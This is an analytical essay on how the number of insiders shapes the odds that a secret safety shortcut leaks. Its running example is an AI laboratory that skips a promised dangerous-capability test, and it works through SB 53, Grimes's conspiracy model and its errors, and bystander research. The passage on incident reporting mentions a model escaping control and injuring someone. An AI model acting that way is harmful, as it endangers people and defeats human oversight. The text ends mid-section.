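# How the number of insiders affects whether a secret safety shortcut is disclosed

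## What a secret safety shortcut is, and what it means to know about one

Companies that do dangerous work usually have to take certain safety steps first, because the law requires it or because they have promised to. Sometimes a company skips or weakens such a step and keeps this secret. Regulators, customers and the public may then depend on an insider to tell them. Writers in management, law, philosophy and mathematics have asked how likely insiders are to do so, and whether a secret becomes harder to keep as more people share it.

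A company takes a safety shortcut when it skips or weakens a safety step that the law, a public promise or its own policy requires. The shortcut is secret while the company keeps it from people entitled to know.

Suppose an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory has promised to run a dangerous-capability test on every new model, but releases one model without testing it. The test checks whether a model can do things that could lead to mass harm, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. If a model crosses a threshold the laboratory set in advance, the laboratory applies stronger safeguards to it. The laboratory lets the public believe it ran the test, and 3, 30 or 300 of its staff know that it did not.

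### What counts as a shortcut

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), helps clarify what counts as a secret safety shortcut. The act requires developers of the largest models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Breaking a published safety commitment can therefore be illegal for these companies, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

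A laboratory may drop the test openly. Under the act, it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. People may dislike the change, but they don't need an insider to learn of it. For up to 30 days, however, the public still reads the old promise. If the laboratory releases a model during that time, it is hard to say whether the shortcut is secret until the laboratory publishes the change or misses the deadline.

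Honest mistakes also fall outside the definition at first. An engineer who misconfigures the test so that it leaves out half its questions has hidden nothing. The act exempts false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, but this exemption does not excuse a failure to follow the framework. The mistake becomes a shortcut once someone notices it and the laboratory knowingly leaves its claim uncorrected.

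Outsiders can see when a legitimate trade secret is being kept from them. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. By the definitions in *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), a study of government secrets, this is a shallow secret: outsiders know that someone is withholding information, but not what it contains. The missing test is a deep secret, in which a small group conceals even the fact that it is concealing something. The distinction comes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who thought deep secrets presumptively unjust because their targets have no reason to start looking.

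Some cases are less clear. Suppose the laboratory ran the test for two days instead of the usual two weeks. If its framework specifies a duration or a set of tasks that the short run doesn't meet, the laboratory has weakened the step. If the framework says only that the laboratory will "assess" dangerous capabilities, two days may satisfy the wording, and the shortcut, if there is one, is publishing a report that lets readers assume the test ran for the full two weeks. (SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about compliance as well as false ones.) When promises are vague, therefore, fewer acts count as shortcuts, and staff are less sure that they have seen one.

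Reporting an incident late can also be a secret shortcut. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. A laboratory that takes 20 days to file an ordinary report has kept a shortcut from the state for five days. Even after it files, the state may not know the report was late, because the act requires the report to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. Perhaps only insiders know when the 15 days began. The public may never see the report, since the act exempts it from the state's public-records law, so who is "entitled to know" depends on the duty.

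A company may also reinterpret a promise. A laboratory that promised a test "before deployment" might decide that an early release to selected users is not deployment. Sometimes that is right, because the act's definition of "deploy" excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A "preview" for thousands of paying customers would be much harder to defend. If the laboratory has told the people who rely on the promise how it now reads it, it has changed its policy openly, but if the new reading exists only in internal documents, staff who know both readings know of a shortcut.

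### Five states of knowledge

An insider is someone who, through their work, knows something about the shortcut that outsiders don't. That knowledge takes several forms, and what insiders can do depends greatly on which form they have.

| State of knowledge | In the example of the missing test |
|---|---|
| Knowing the whole | A manager knows that the laboratory promised the test, that nobody ran it and that the public believes otherwise |
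| Knowing a part | An engineer knows that nobody ran the test but has never read the promise |
| Suspecting | A colleague notices that the testing team had nothing to do before the release and wonders why |
| Being able to infer it from records | An analyst with access to the test logs could find the gap but has had no reason to look |
| Holding proof | A team member has the message in which an executive cancelled the test |

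People who know the whole secret don't always have proof of it, and people with proof don't always know the whole secret. An assistant may file the executive's message without understanding it, and so have proof while knowing only part of the secret. A manager who learned everything in conversation may have nothing to show an outsider.

People also move between the states, often by talking to each other. Pozen points out that people who know something is hidden, but not what it is, can pool what they know and work out the rest, and that they do this better as their number grows. The engineer who knows that no test took place needs only one conversation with the colleague who wrote the public promise to discover the shortcut. The group keeping the secret may try to prevent this by deliberately dividing the information, which is known as compartmentalisation.

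Holding proof should be considered separately because it seems to affect whether people speak up. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations. Among those who had observed apparent wrongdoing, people were more likely to report it if they had convincing evidence or if the wrongdoing was serious. This kind of survey cannot establish cause, and people who have already reported may remember their evidence as stronger than it was. Even so, proof probably makes some difference to a person about to accuse an employer.

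### Three different counts

The insider count, N, is the number of insiders who know enough to disclose the shortcut. It is different from the number of people on the staff list and the number management told, although "How many people knew?" can refer to any of the three.

The counts can differ greatly. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) modelled mathematically how long conspiracies last, using head counts for three exposed scandals. For PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, he used the agency's total staff of 30,000, while noting that far fewer would have known of it. For the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin had become available, he used 6,700, the modern officer staff of the entire Public Health Service, although the work chiefly concerned one small division.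 For flawed forensic work at the FBI, he used 500 forensic staff. The laboratory had 28 dedicated hair analysts, but the problems extended beyond hair analysis.

Grimes deliberately chose high figures for the number of people involved. One leak among more people implies a lower chance that each person leaks, and he wanted an estimate that favored the conspirators. In the FBI case, replacing 500 with 28 raises the estimated chance that any one person leaks in a year about eighteenfold.

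The number of people management told about the shortcut can be higher or lower than N. It leaves out the analyst who found the gap in the logs, and it includes people who attended the meeting but didn't understand it. The number of people the law protects is also different from N. SB 53's special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors from the special protections among the changes to the bill, so a contractor who has the proof counts toward N but doesn't have those protections.

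### Disclosure, whistleblowing and exposure

Disclosure means passing the information, deliberately or accidentally, to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it. Whistleblowing is narrower. In the standard definition, from *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to do something about them.

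Near and Miceli counted people who complain internally as whistleblowers, although some earlier writers had used the word only for people who go outside the organisation. They did so partly because a complaint to anyone shows that somebody has noticed the wrongdoing and intends to stop it. They also counted auditors and others whose job is to report wrongdoing, because such people may face unofficial pressure to stay silent. But a whistleblower must lack the authority to end the practice, so a chief executive who learns of the missing test and orders it run is not one.

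Near and Miceli treat whistleblowing as a process with four decisions. The observer judges whether the act is wrong, then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop, and then whether to punish the person who reported it. It may ignore the report or discredit its author instead of stopping, so a disclosure can change nothing.

Exposure, as distinct from disclosure, is the state in which outsiders know of the shortcut and believe it exists. Frederic Whitehurst, the whistleblower in the FBI case, sent his superiors several hundred letters about bad forensic work between 1992 and 1997, and according to Grimes they ignored the letters. Each letter was a disclosure, but exposure came only in 1998. Disclosure to outsiders may not lead to exposure either. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that leaks and confessions do not reliably convince experts or the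 mainstream press, and that a secret can survive if most of the people who matter do not believe it. His examples include confessions in famous assassination cases, though he grants that many such confessions are dubious. Part of the difficulty is that outsiders have to pick out a true report from a number of false ones.

### How a shortcut comes to light

An insider who decides to speak about the missing test can tell a supervisor or an internal safety office, report to a regulator, leak to a journalist, or resign and explain why in public. If the insider resigns without explaining why, outsiders may learn that something is wrong at the laboratory, which turns a deep secret into a shallow one, but they do not learn that a test is missing.

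The remaining routes to disclosure don't require an insider to decide anything. Someone may send the test schedule to the wrong address. An outside researcher may probe the released model, find a dangerous ability and ask why the laboratory's own test missed it. The number of insiders doesn't affect the researcher's work, but it can affect other discoveries by outsiders. Pozen notes that a larger group of insiders communicates more, which leaves more traces for outsiders to find.

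No census of safety shortcuts exists, but the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has data on how a related kind of wrongdoing comes to light, namely fraud by employees and managers against their own organisations. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, and 55 per cent of the tips came from employees, so employee tips accounted for roughly a quarter of all detections. Internal audit found 15 per cent and management review 13 per cent. No other route, including accident and notice from the police, accounted for more than 5 per cent. Whistleblowers who went to a person instead of a hotline most often told their direct supervisor first (32 per cent).

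These figures suggest that insiders matter a great deal, but they do not apply directly to safety shortcuts. The employer is the victim of the frauds that ACFE studies, so a supervisor usually has reason to welcome a report of one. A safety shortcut may benefit the employer, and the supervisor may have ordered it. The sample also contains only frauds that somebody found. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, makes the same point about conspiracies: nobody can count the ones that stayed secret, so the share that has been exposed is unknown.

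### Three, thirty or three hundred

If 3 people know about the missing test, they might be the executive who cancelled it, the head of testing and the author of the release report. If 30 know, they might also include the testing team and the release managers. If 300 know, they might include most of the people who worked on the model. In practice, these groups differ in more than size. Pozen argues that telling a few government lawyers, whose first duty is to enforce the law, can dramatically change a secret's chances of staying secret, whereas intelligence officers from one agency tend to share a background and a habit of silence. Isolating the effect of numbers requires imagining 300 people much like the first 3, with the same evidence and the same reasons to speak or keep quiet.

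The comparison also needs a fixed period, because a secret is more likely to come out in ten years than in one. The individual disclosure rate, p, is the chance that one insider discloses within a year. The models differ on how the yearly chance of exposure changes when the number of insiders, N, rises from 3 to 300. They combine p and N differently because p may depend on how many others know, and because one disclosure may not be enough to convince outsiders.

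## If each insider leaks independently: the basic formula and its flaws

In the simplest model, every insider has the same yearly chance of disclosing the shortcut, each decides independently, and one disclosure ends the secret. Adding insiders can therefore make disclosure much more likely. The best-known attempt to calculate how long a large group can keep a secret uses a version of this model, and readers found a mistake in its mathematics within three days of publication.

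### Deriving the formula

If an insider has a chance p of disclosing within a year, the chance that this person stays silent for the year is 1 − p. Two independent insiders both stay silent with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), just as two coins both land heads with probability ½ × ½. For N insiders the figure is (1 − p)^N. Over t years it is (1 − p)^(Nt), because every further year gives each of the N people another chance to speak. The chance of at least one disclosure is the remainder:

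1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

Nobody knows the true value of p for a safety shortcut. If it were 1 per cent, or a tenth of that, the laboratory with the missing test would face these chances of a disclosure within one year:

| Individual disclosure rate (p) | 3 insiders | 30 insiders | 300 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

The same numbers recur in the second row because making each person ten times less likely to speak has almost the same effect as having a tenth as many people. Time works the same way. Thirty insiders have as many chances to speak in ten years as 300 insiders have in one year, so the chance of a leak depends on the total number of insider-years.

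When the chance of disclosure is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of insiders. It levels off as the number rises further. At p = 1 per cent, going from 300 insiders to 600 raises the chance of disclosure within a year by less than five percentage points. But the waiting time keeps shrinking. At the same p, the chance of a disclosure reaches one half after about 23 years with 3 insiders, 2.3 years with 30, and less than three months with 300.

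### Grimes's version

Grimes, whose head counts for three exposed scandals appear above, was a physicist doing cancer research at Oxford when he published his model in 2016. People who believed in scientific conspiracies often wrote to him, and he wanted to know whether plots as large as the ones they described could stay secret. His model covers only leaks by insiders, deliberate or accidental, and assumes that any single leak would expose the plot.

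His formula for the chance that a secret has come out after t years is L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ is the expected number of leaks per year. The formula treats leaks as a Poisson process, in which events happen at random but at a steady average rate, and e^(−tφ) is the chance that none has happened yet. For φ he used 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one of N people leaks within a year.

He calculated p from the three scandals by assuming that each secret's chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time it came out.

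| Case | People counted | Years kept secret | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He took the lowest of the three, about 4 in a million, as the best case for conspirators, and applied it to plots he did not believe existed. If NASA had faked the moon landings and all 411,000 people it employed in 1965 knew, the chance of exposure would pass 95 per cent after 3.7 years. It would pass 95 per cent after 3.2 years if 714,000 drug company staff were suppressing a cancer cure, and after about 35 years if a vaccine cover-up were confined to the 22,000 staff of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control.

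From these results, Grimes concluded that "large conspiracies (≥1000 agents) quickly become untenable and prone to failure". Oxford University's press release, *Too many minions spoil the plot* (2016), said a plot could involve at most 2,521 people to last five years, fewer than 1,000 to last more than a decade, and fewer than 125 to last a century.

Grimes set these limits at the point where the chance of exposure reaches only 5 per cent, so they are stricter than they sound. At his best-case p, a group of 1,000 has about a 4 per cent chance of exposure over ten years (his table puts the ten-year limit at 1,257 people) and would take about 170 years to reach an even chance. With the FBI value of p, the same group would reach an even chance in about three years. The claim about groups of 1,000 therefore doesn't follow from the p he used for his main results. His case against plots involving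 hundreds of thousands of people is much stronger.

### The correction, and an error that remained

Grimes also modelled groups that shrink over time because their members die or are removed. For a group of 5,000 that gradually died of old age, his curve showed the chance of exposure rising to 38 per cent after 29 years and then falling. The curve was supposed to show the chance that the secret had already come out, which cannot fall. A reader, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to a medical trial in which dead patients come back to life. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, wrote a simulation and found that the error arose because the formula treated the group at each date as if it had always been as small as it was on that date.

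Grimes accepted the point on the day the reader posted it. His *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced tφ with the sum of φ over the whole period (an integral), so each year contributes according to the number of people who knew at the time. The curves no longer fall. For a one-off event whose participants slowly die, he also replaced his limit of about 650 people with one of about 1,328 over ten years. He said his conclusions stood because they rested on groups of constant size. nmrqip had agreed that the results for constant groups were unaffected.

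The corrected form suits a safety shortcut better because the number of insiders may well grow. If 3 people know about the missing test in the first year, 30 in the second and 300 in the third, the total is 333 insider-years. At p = 1 per cent, the chance of at least one disclosure by the end of the third year is about 96 per cent.

The corrected paper still contains a second error. The Poisson formula requires a rate, the expected number of leaks per year, but Grimes used the probability of at least one leak in a year, which can never exceed 1. If 411,000 people each have a 4.09 in a million chance of leaking in a year, the expected number of leaks is about 1.68 a year, but his formula uses 0.81.

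Because φ cannot exceed 1, his formula limits the chance of exposure within one year to 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent, even if a billion people know the secret. The chance also takes at least three years to reach 95 per cent. This is why the largest plots in his paper all take between 3.1 and 3.7 years to reach that level, although their sizes differ considerably. With the true rate, the moon-landing plot reaches 95 per cent in about 1.8 years instead of 3.7, and the cancer plot in about one year instead of 3.2.

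*Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), on the Dutch sceptics' website Kloptdatwel, pointed this out in a footnote before the correction appeared. It gave the right exponent for a group of constant size, t × N × p, and noted that the two versions nearly agree when N × p is small. They nearly agree for the three scandals, so the error barely changes the estimates of p. Correcting it lowers the PRISM estimate, for example, from 4.09 to 3.85 in a million.

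The error reappeared in a different form when Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the model to claims that the pandemic was a hoax or that 5G radio signals caused the disease. He kept the same expression for φ and the same best-case p, but counted time in weeks. Even a huge group can expect only a small fraction of a leak in a single week, so treating a probability as a rate causes almost no error. Mostly because of this change of units, a plot by 887,000 drug company staff reached a 95 per cent chance of exposure in 45 weeks, whereas his earlier paper had given 714,000 such staff more than three years.

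The error understates the chance of exposure that the assumptions imply, so it doesn't weaken Grimes's argument that enormous plots are unlikely to stay secret. But it matters for smaller groups if p is high. For 300 insiders and p = 1 per cent, his formula gives a 61 per cent chance of exposure within a year, but the correct figure is 95 per cent.

### What three scandals can show about p

In a comment thread on the journal's website, Robbins pointed out that the FBI estimate of p is more than 50 times either of the other two, and argued that nobody could derive a general value from so few cases. Chris Bauch, the paper's handling editor, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest. That is a fair defence of the claim that 400,000 people could not keep a secret, because even the lowest value is high enough to support it. But for 300 people,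 the chance of disclosure within a year is 0.1 per cent with the lowest value and 7 per cent with the highest.

Uncertainty about the head counts makes p even more uncertain. Hagen argues that an institution's size is not even a rough guide to how many people inside it know a secret. He suggests that a faked moon landing might have needed only a few hundred people who could have revealed the truth, about a thousandth of Grimes's figure. At the same p, that would raise the time to a 95 per cent chance of exposure from 3.7 years to about 1,800 years.

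But Hagen's correction should also apply to the scandals from which Grimes derived p. If only 1 per cent of NSA staff knew about PRISM, the true p is about 100 times his estimate. If only 1 per cent of NASA staff would have known about a faked landing, the two corrections cancel and the answer is still 3.7 years. The overcounting leads people to seriously underestimate the leak rate when they multiply a p derived from staff lists by a careful count of insiders, as one would for a safety shortcut.

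There is some evidence of how large the overcounting could be. Schneier on Security's *The NSA's Ragtime Surveillance Program and the Need for Leaks* relays a book's claims about another NSA programme. According to the book, about three dozen NSA officials had access to its intercepted data on domestic counter-terrorism, and some 1,000 people outside the agency knew its full details. If about 1,000 people knew about PRISM, p would be about 30 times Grimes's estimate. At the other extreme, the FBI count could shrink from 500 to the 28 hair analysts. The chance of a disclosure within a year then varies enormously:

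| Basis for p | p per year | 3 insiders | 30 insiders | 300 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, all 30,000 staff | 0.0004% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| PRISM, if 1,000 people knew | 0.012% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| FBI, 500 forensic staff | 0.025% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% |
| FBI, 28 hair analysts | 0.44% | 1.3% | 12% | 73% |

In his 2021 paper, Grimes answered the objection that only part of an organisation might know. He argued that a secret of this kind in medicine could not stay within a small group, because scientists check each other's claims and would discover the deception. That may be a good answer for claims that thousands of independent researchers can test, such as whether a virus exists, but it works poorly for the missing test, because outside researchers can't tell from examining the released model whether the laboratory ran its own test. In his sensitivity analysis, Grimes varied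 p by a factor of 100 but considered only groups of 25,000 to 1 million. Ross concludes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind cannot rule out small groups that never need to add members.

The durations are also open to dispute. Grimes counted the Tuskegee secret from 1947 because, he argued, the study became unethical once penicillin was available. Hagen objects that doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932, and that the duration should measure how long people kept the secret, not how long it had been wrong. Using 40 years instead of 25 lowers the Tuskegee estimate from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million. Even with that lower p, Grimes's formula gives a moon-landing plot only 4.6 years before exposure.

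Hagen also argues from this case that if 6,700 people really kept a secret for 40 years, no calculation can safely rule out another secret of that size lasting as long. He is right, and the model leads to the same conclusion, since the revised p gives such a secret an even chance of lasting 40 years. But one case cannot show that such secrets usually last, and Hagen himself doubts that 6,700 people knew.

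Grimes describes his values of p as lower bounds, but they are lower bounds only if the chance of exposure had reached one half when each secret came out, and nobody can observe that chance. If PRISM came out when the chance was only 10 per cent, the true p is about one-seventh of his estimate.

Secrets that have come out are especially likely to have been unlucky in this way. Suppose 100 companies each have a secret shortcut known to 10 insiders, and p is 1 per cent in all of them. After six years, about 45 of the secrets have come out, taking 2.7 years on average. Someone who saw only those 45 cases would estimate p at nearly 4 per cent. The bias would be worse if p varied between companies, because those with the lowest p would hardly ever appear in the data.

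Grimes acknowledged that using exposed plots might make his p too high. He thought his other cautious choices more than made up for this, and noted that even relatively small conspiracies, such as Watergate, had come out quickly. But Watergate was also exposed, so using it as evidence introduces the same bias. His high head counts lower p, perhaps by a factor of 100 or more, but selecting exposed cases raises it by an unknown amount, so we can't tell which effect is larger.

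### One leak, a constant p and a different employer

The formula gives the chance of at least one disclosure, which equals the chance of exposure only if the first disclosure convinces outsiders. Hagen thinks Grimes's argument depends on this assumption and that it is false, because NSA employees had disclosed relevant information before Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, but their disclosures had little effect. If 300 insiders each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year (p = 1 per cent) and outsiders believe every disclosure, the chance of exposure within the year is 95 per cent. If each disclosure instead has a 10 per cent chance of convincing outsiders, independently of the others, the chance falls to 26 per cent, the same as if p were 0.1 per cent and outsiders believed every disclosure.

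Grimes recorded how long each scandal took to be exposed and treated that as the time to the first leak. His p is therefore closer to the chance that an insider exposes the secret in a given year than to the chance that an insider discloses it. The chance of disclosure must be at least as high as the chance of exposure, and it was clearly higher in the FBI case, where the whistleblower had been writing to his superiors for years.

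The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen quotes, raises a different objection, that none of the people who revealed the three scandals was a conspirator. Whitehurst, for example, exposed forensic fraud in which he had taken no part. Hagen replies that all three revelations still came from people inside the institutions. Dentith's objection would be serious if N counted only those who had agreed to keep the secret, but it has little force if N counts everyone who learned of it through their work.

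The value of p is also unlikely to stay constant. Robbins notes that some secrets become less important to protect as the years pass, and that papers can turn up in an attic after their owner has died. Grimes considered the possibility that p might rise if conspirators started to disappear and the others panicked, but he had no data on how p changes over time and left this out of his main results. The formula still works if p changes, provided that the calculation uses each year's value. A forecast that applies the first year's p to a whole decade could be far too high or far too low.

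Differences between colleagues are less of a problem. Suppose that 30 of the 300 insiders each have a 10 per cent chance of disclosing in a year and the other 270 would never do so. The average p is still 1 per cent, and the chance of at least one disclosure is 96 per cent, almost the same as if all 300 were alike. The chance is much harder to predict if only 3 of these people are insiders, because it is zero unless at least one of the 30 is among them.

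The last assumption is that a p estimated in one organisation applies in another. All three of Grimes's cases come from US government bodies. Robbins points out that two are in law enforcement or security, where secrecy is part of the job and breaking it can have extremely serious consequences. In the third, the Tuskegee study, the researchers published their work in medical journals, and Hagen observes that many of those involved seem to have kept believing the study was justified even after penicillin had proved effective. A low p in that case may mean that few people saw anything to report. Grimes expected p to vary markedly with how invested people are in a plot. None of his cases resembles a private company that has broken a published safety promise, so his estimates are a weak guide to p in such a company.

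### When insiders are not independent

The assumption of independence affects the answer most. Colleagues share managers, contracts and loyalties, and may all believe the shortcut was harmless, so whatever keeps one of them silent may keep the others silent too.

Suppose that companies fall into two kinds. In 10 per cent of them, every insider has a 10 per cent chance of disclosing within a year. In the other 90 per cent, no insider would ever disclose. The average p across all companies is 1 per cent, exactly as before, but the chance of at least one disclosure within a year is very different:

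| | 3 insiders | 30 insiders | 300 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1% in every company | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| p = 10% in one company in ten, 0 in the rest | 2.7% | 9.6% | 10% |

The two assumptions give nearly the same result with 3 insiders but differ almost tenfold with 300. In companies where people speak, 30 insiders already make disclosure nearly certain, so adding 270 more makes little difference, and in silent companies no number is enough. Waiting doesn't help either, because a secret that 300 people have kept for a year is almost certainly in a silent company, where it will stay secret.

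Real companies are unlikely to divide so neatly. If insiders in the quieter companies had a p of 0.1 per cent instead of 0, and those in the others 9.1 per cent, keeping the average at 1 per cent, the chance of a disclosure with 300 insiders would be 33 per cent. Whenever p varies between companies and there is more than one insider, the average chance of disclosure is lower than the formula gives for the average p. This is because the chance of disclosure rises more slowly as p increases, so a high p in one company cannot make up for a low p in another.

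This also weakens the familiar argument that if something were wrong, someone would have talked. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied a similar problem with repeated measurements in *Too good to be true*. If there is even a small chance that a single fault affects all the measurements, a long run of agreeing results justifies less confidence than it seems to, and agreement can eventually become a reason for doubt. The silence of many colleagues is likewise weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than it seems.

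Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a laboratory skipped its test, and knows that 300 people would be aware of a skipped test. A year passes and nobody says anything. If insiders are independent and p is 1 per cent, the outsider should now put the chance of a skipped test at about 5 per cent. If instead nine companies in ten are completely silent, as in the table, the chance falls only to 47 per cent.

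## Why each witness may be less likely to report when others know too

Insiders can also become less likely to report a shortcut because they know that others are aware of it. An engineer who is the only person to notice the missing test knows that the secret will last unless she speaks. If 29 colleagues have noticed it too, she can hope that one of them will speak and take the consequences. If they all reason this way, each insider's probability of reporting (p) falls as the number of insiders (N) rises, and a larger group may be no more likely to disclose the shortcut than a smaller one.

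### The reporting game

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann gave this problem its standard form, a game in which one volunteer can secure a benefit for everyone but must bear the burden alone.

In the case of the missing test, suppose that every insider gains b if anyone reports it. This gain could be relief that the laboratory will now test a dangerous model. Anyone who reports also loses c, which might be a job. If two people report, both lose c. If nobody reports, nobody gains or loses anything. We assume that b is larger than c, and that the insiders choose once, at the same time and without discussing it.

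A lone insider reports because b − c is greater than zero. With two or more insiders, each would prefer that someone else report. The game has stable outcomes in which one person reports and the rest stay silent, but it doesn't determine who reports, and the insiders may be afraid to discuss it. Game theorists therefore usually study the symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone reports with the same probability and nobody can do better by changing their own probability.

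Let the game cover one year, so that this probability is p. An insider who reports gets b − c for certain. An insider who stays silent gets b if at least one of the N − 1 others reports, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1). In equilibrium the two choices must be worth the same, since otherwise everyone would pick the better one:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b, so each insider reports with probability

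p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

and the chance that nobody reports, (1 − p)^N, is

(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If reporting costs half as much as it gains (c/b = 0.5), the results are:

| Insiders (N) | Chance that a given insider reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 29% | 65% |
| 10 | 7% | 54% |
| 30 | 2.4% | 51% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 50% |

The chance of a report levels off at 50 per cent as the group grows. An insider is undecided about reporting only when the chance that all the others stay silent equals c/b. In a large group, including one more person hardly changes that chance, so the chance that everyone stays silent is also about c/b, or 50 per cent in this example. Adding insiders cannot raise the chance of a report above this limit, but lowering c, the cost of reporting, can. A law that halved c would raise the limit to 75 per cent.

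All this waiting gains the insiders nothing on average. Each can expect b − c, exactly what they would get by reporting for certain.

If insiders leak independently, each with probability p of 1 per cent, the chance of a disclosure rises from 3 per cent with 3 insiders to 95 per cent with 300. In the volunteer's dilemma, it falls from 65 to 50 per cent over the same range. These figures depend on illustrative values, so their levels mean little, but it matters that they move in opposite directions. They do so because the independent formula keeps p fixed as the number of insiders, N, grows, whereas in the game p shrinks slightly faster than N grows.

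If the game is even roughly right, a leak rate measured in a large organisation is a poor guide to the rate in a small group. At c/b = 0.5, each insider's probability of reporting, p, would be about 0.002 per cent among 30,000 insiders, the head count Grimes used for PRISM, and 29 per cent among 3.

The N in the formula is the number of insiders each insider believes there are. Compartmentalisation can make that belief too high or too low. In this model, if thirty people knew about the missing test and each thought nobody else did, all thirty would report it. A lone insider who wrongly believed that 29 others knew might leave the reporting to them.

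### Why people hold back when others are present

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of a person to act less when others could act instead. Psychologists began to study it after a woman was murdered in New York in 1964, reportedly in front of many witnesses who did nothing, although the reports were exaggerated (Jarrett, 2016, *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility*). In Darley and Latané's *Bystander intervention in emergencies* (1968), people who believed that more bystanders were present were less likely to intervene in an emergency, and slower when they did, even when the other bystanders did not exist. Two later reviews covered more than 200 experiments in total. Individuals helped less in groups in 89 per cent of the studies in the first review and 70 per cent in the second.

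In the volunteer's dilemma, the engineer's silence is strategic, because she wants someone to report the missing test but is waiting for a colleague to do it. Psychologists usually offer other explanations. She may feel less guilty about her silence when 29 others are silent too, which is what many of them mean by diffusion of responsibility. She may see her colleagues carrying on as normal and conclude that someone must have had a good reason to drop the test, while they conclude the same from watching her. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Or she may fear looking foolish if she has misunderstood.

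These explanations apply differently to a safety shortcut. If the engineer has proof, she should be less likely to take her colleagues' calm as reassurance, but she still has no reason to stop waiting for one of them to act. If she learned that none of them would report, she would have no reason to wait, but she might still feel only one-thirtieth responsible.

Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, tried to isolate the effect of waiting for someone else to help. He assigned 80 people at the University of Copenhagen to be bystanders or victims. Each victim started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Bystanders, alone or in groups of two or four, chose how many seconds they would wait before helping if nobody else had. They knew exactly what the victim was losing, so they couldn't mistake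 the situation for harmless.

| | 1 bystander | 2 bystanders | 4 bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders who chose to help at once | 61% | 18% | 11% |
| Bystanders who chose never to help | 25% | 29% | 35% |
| Victims who received help | 75% | 93% | 98% |

People in groups mostly switched from helping at once to helping later. Campos-Mercade argues that if they had felt less responsible, they would have refused altogether, and that their delay suggests they still meant to help but hoped someone else would go first. However, the share who never helped rose by ten percentage points between the smallest and largest groups, so a weaker sense of responsibility may have played some part.

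Another experiment gives more support to the psychological account. In *The bystander effect in an N-person dictator game*, Panchanathan, Frankenhuis and Silk (2013) found that people gave less money when others could give to the same recipient, even when they knew what the others would do. If they had held back only to see whether someone else would act, they should have stopped once they knew. But waiting makes more sense for insiders than it did for these givers, because extra gifts still help a recipient, while a second report of the missing test may add nothing.

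Campos-Mercade's results also show a limit of the one-shot game. Insiders usually have months to decide, so someone who would report if nobody else did can wait, see that nobody has, and then report. In that case a larger group delays disclosure instead of preventing it. But in the rounds he ran in real time, the clock stopped for everyone when one bystander helped, so the others could tell that someone had. Insiders often can't tell, because a report to a regulator or an internal office may stay confidential for months. The engineer could therefore keep waiting because she assumes that someone has already reported.

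### Whether larger groups fail more often

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the larger a group, the less likely it is to secure even a minimal amount of something that benefits all its members. *Let George Do It*, a paper on the volunteer's dilemma, gives the example of a hazard that goes unreported because everyone believes someone else will call. The dilemma's equilibrium formula supports Olson's claim, but most laboratory groups have not behaved as the formula predicts.

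*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested groups of 2 to 12 people. Each member received 1 unit of money if anyone volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering cost 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 each person stood to gain. The observed rates below come from a model that *Application*, a later re-analysis, fitted to the same data. The last column shows the chance those rates imply if people choose independently.

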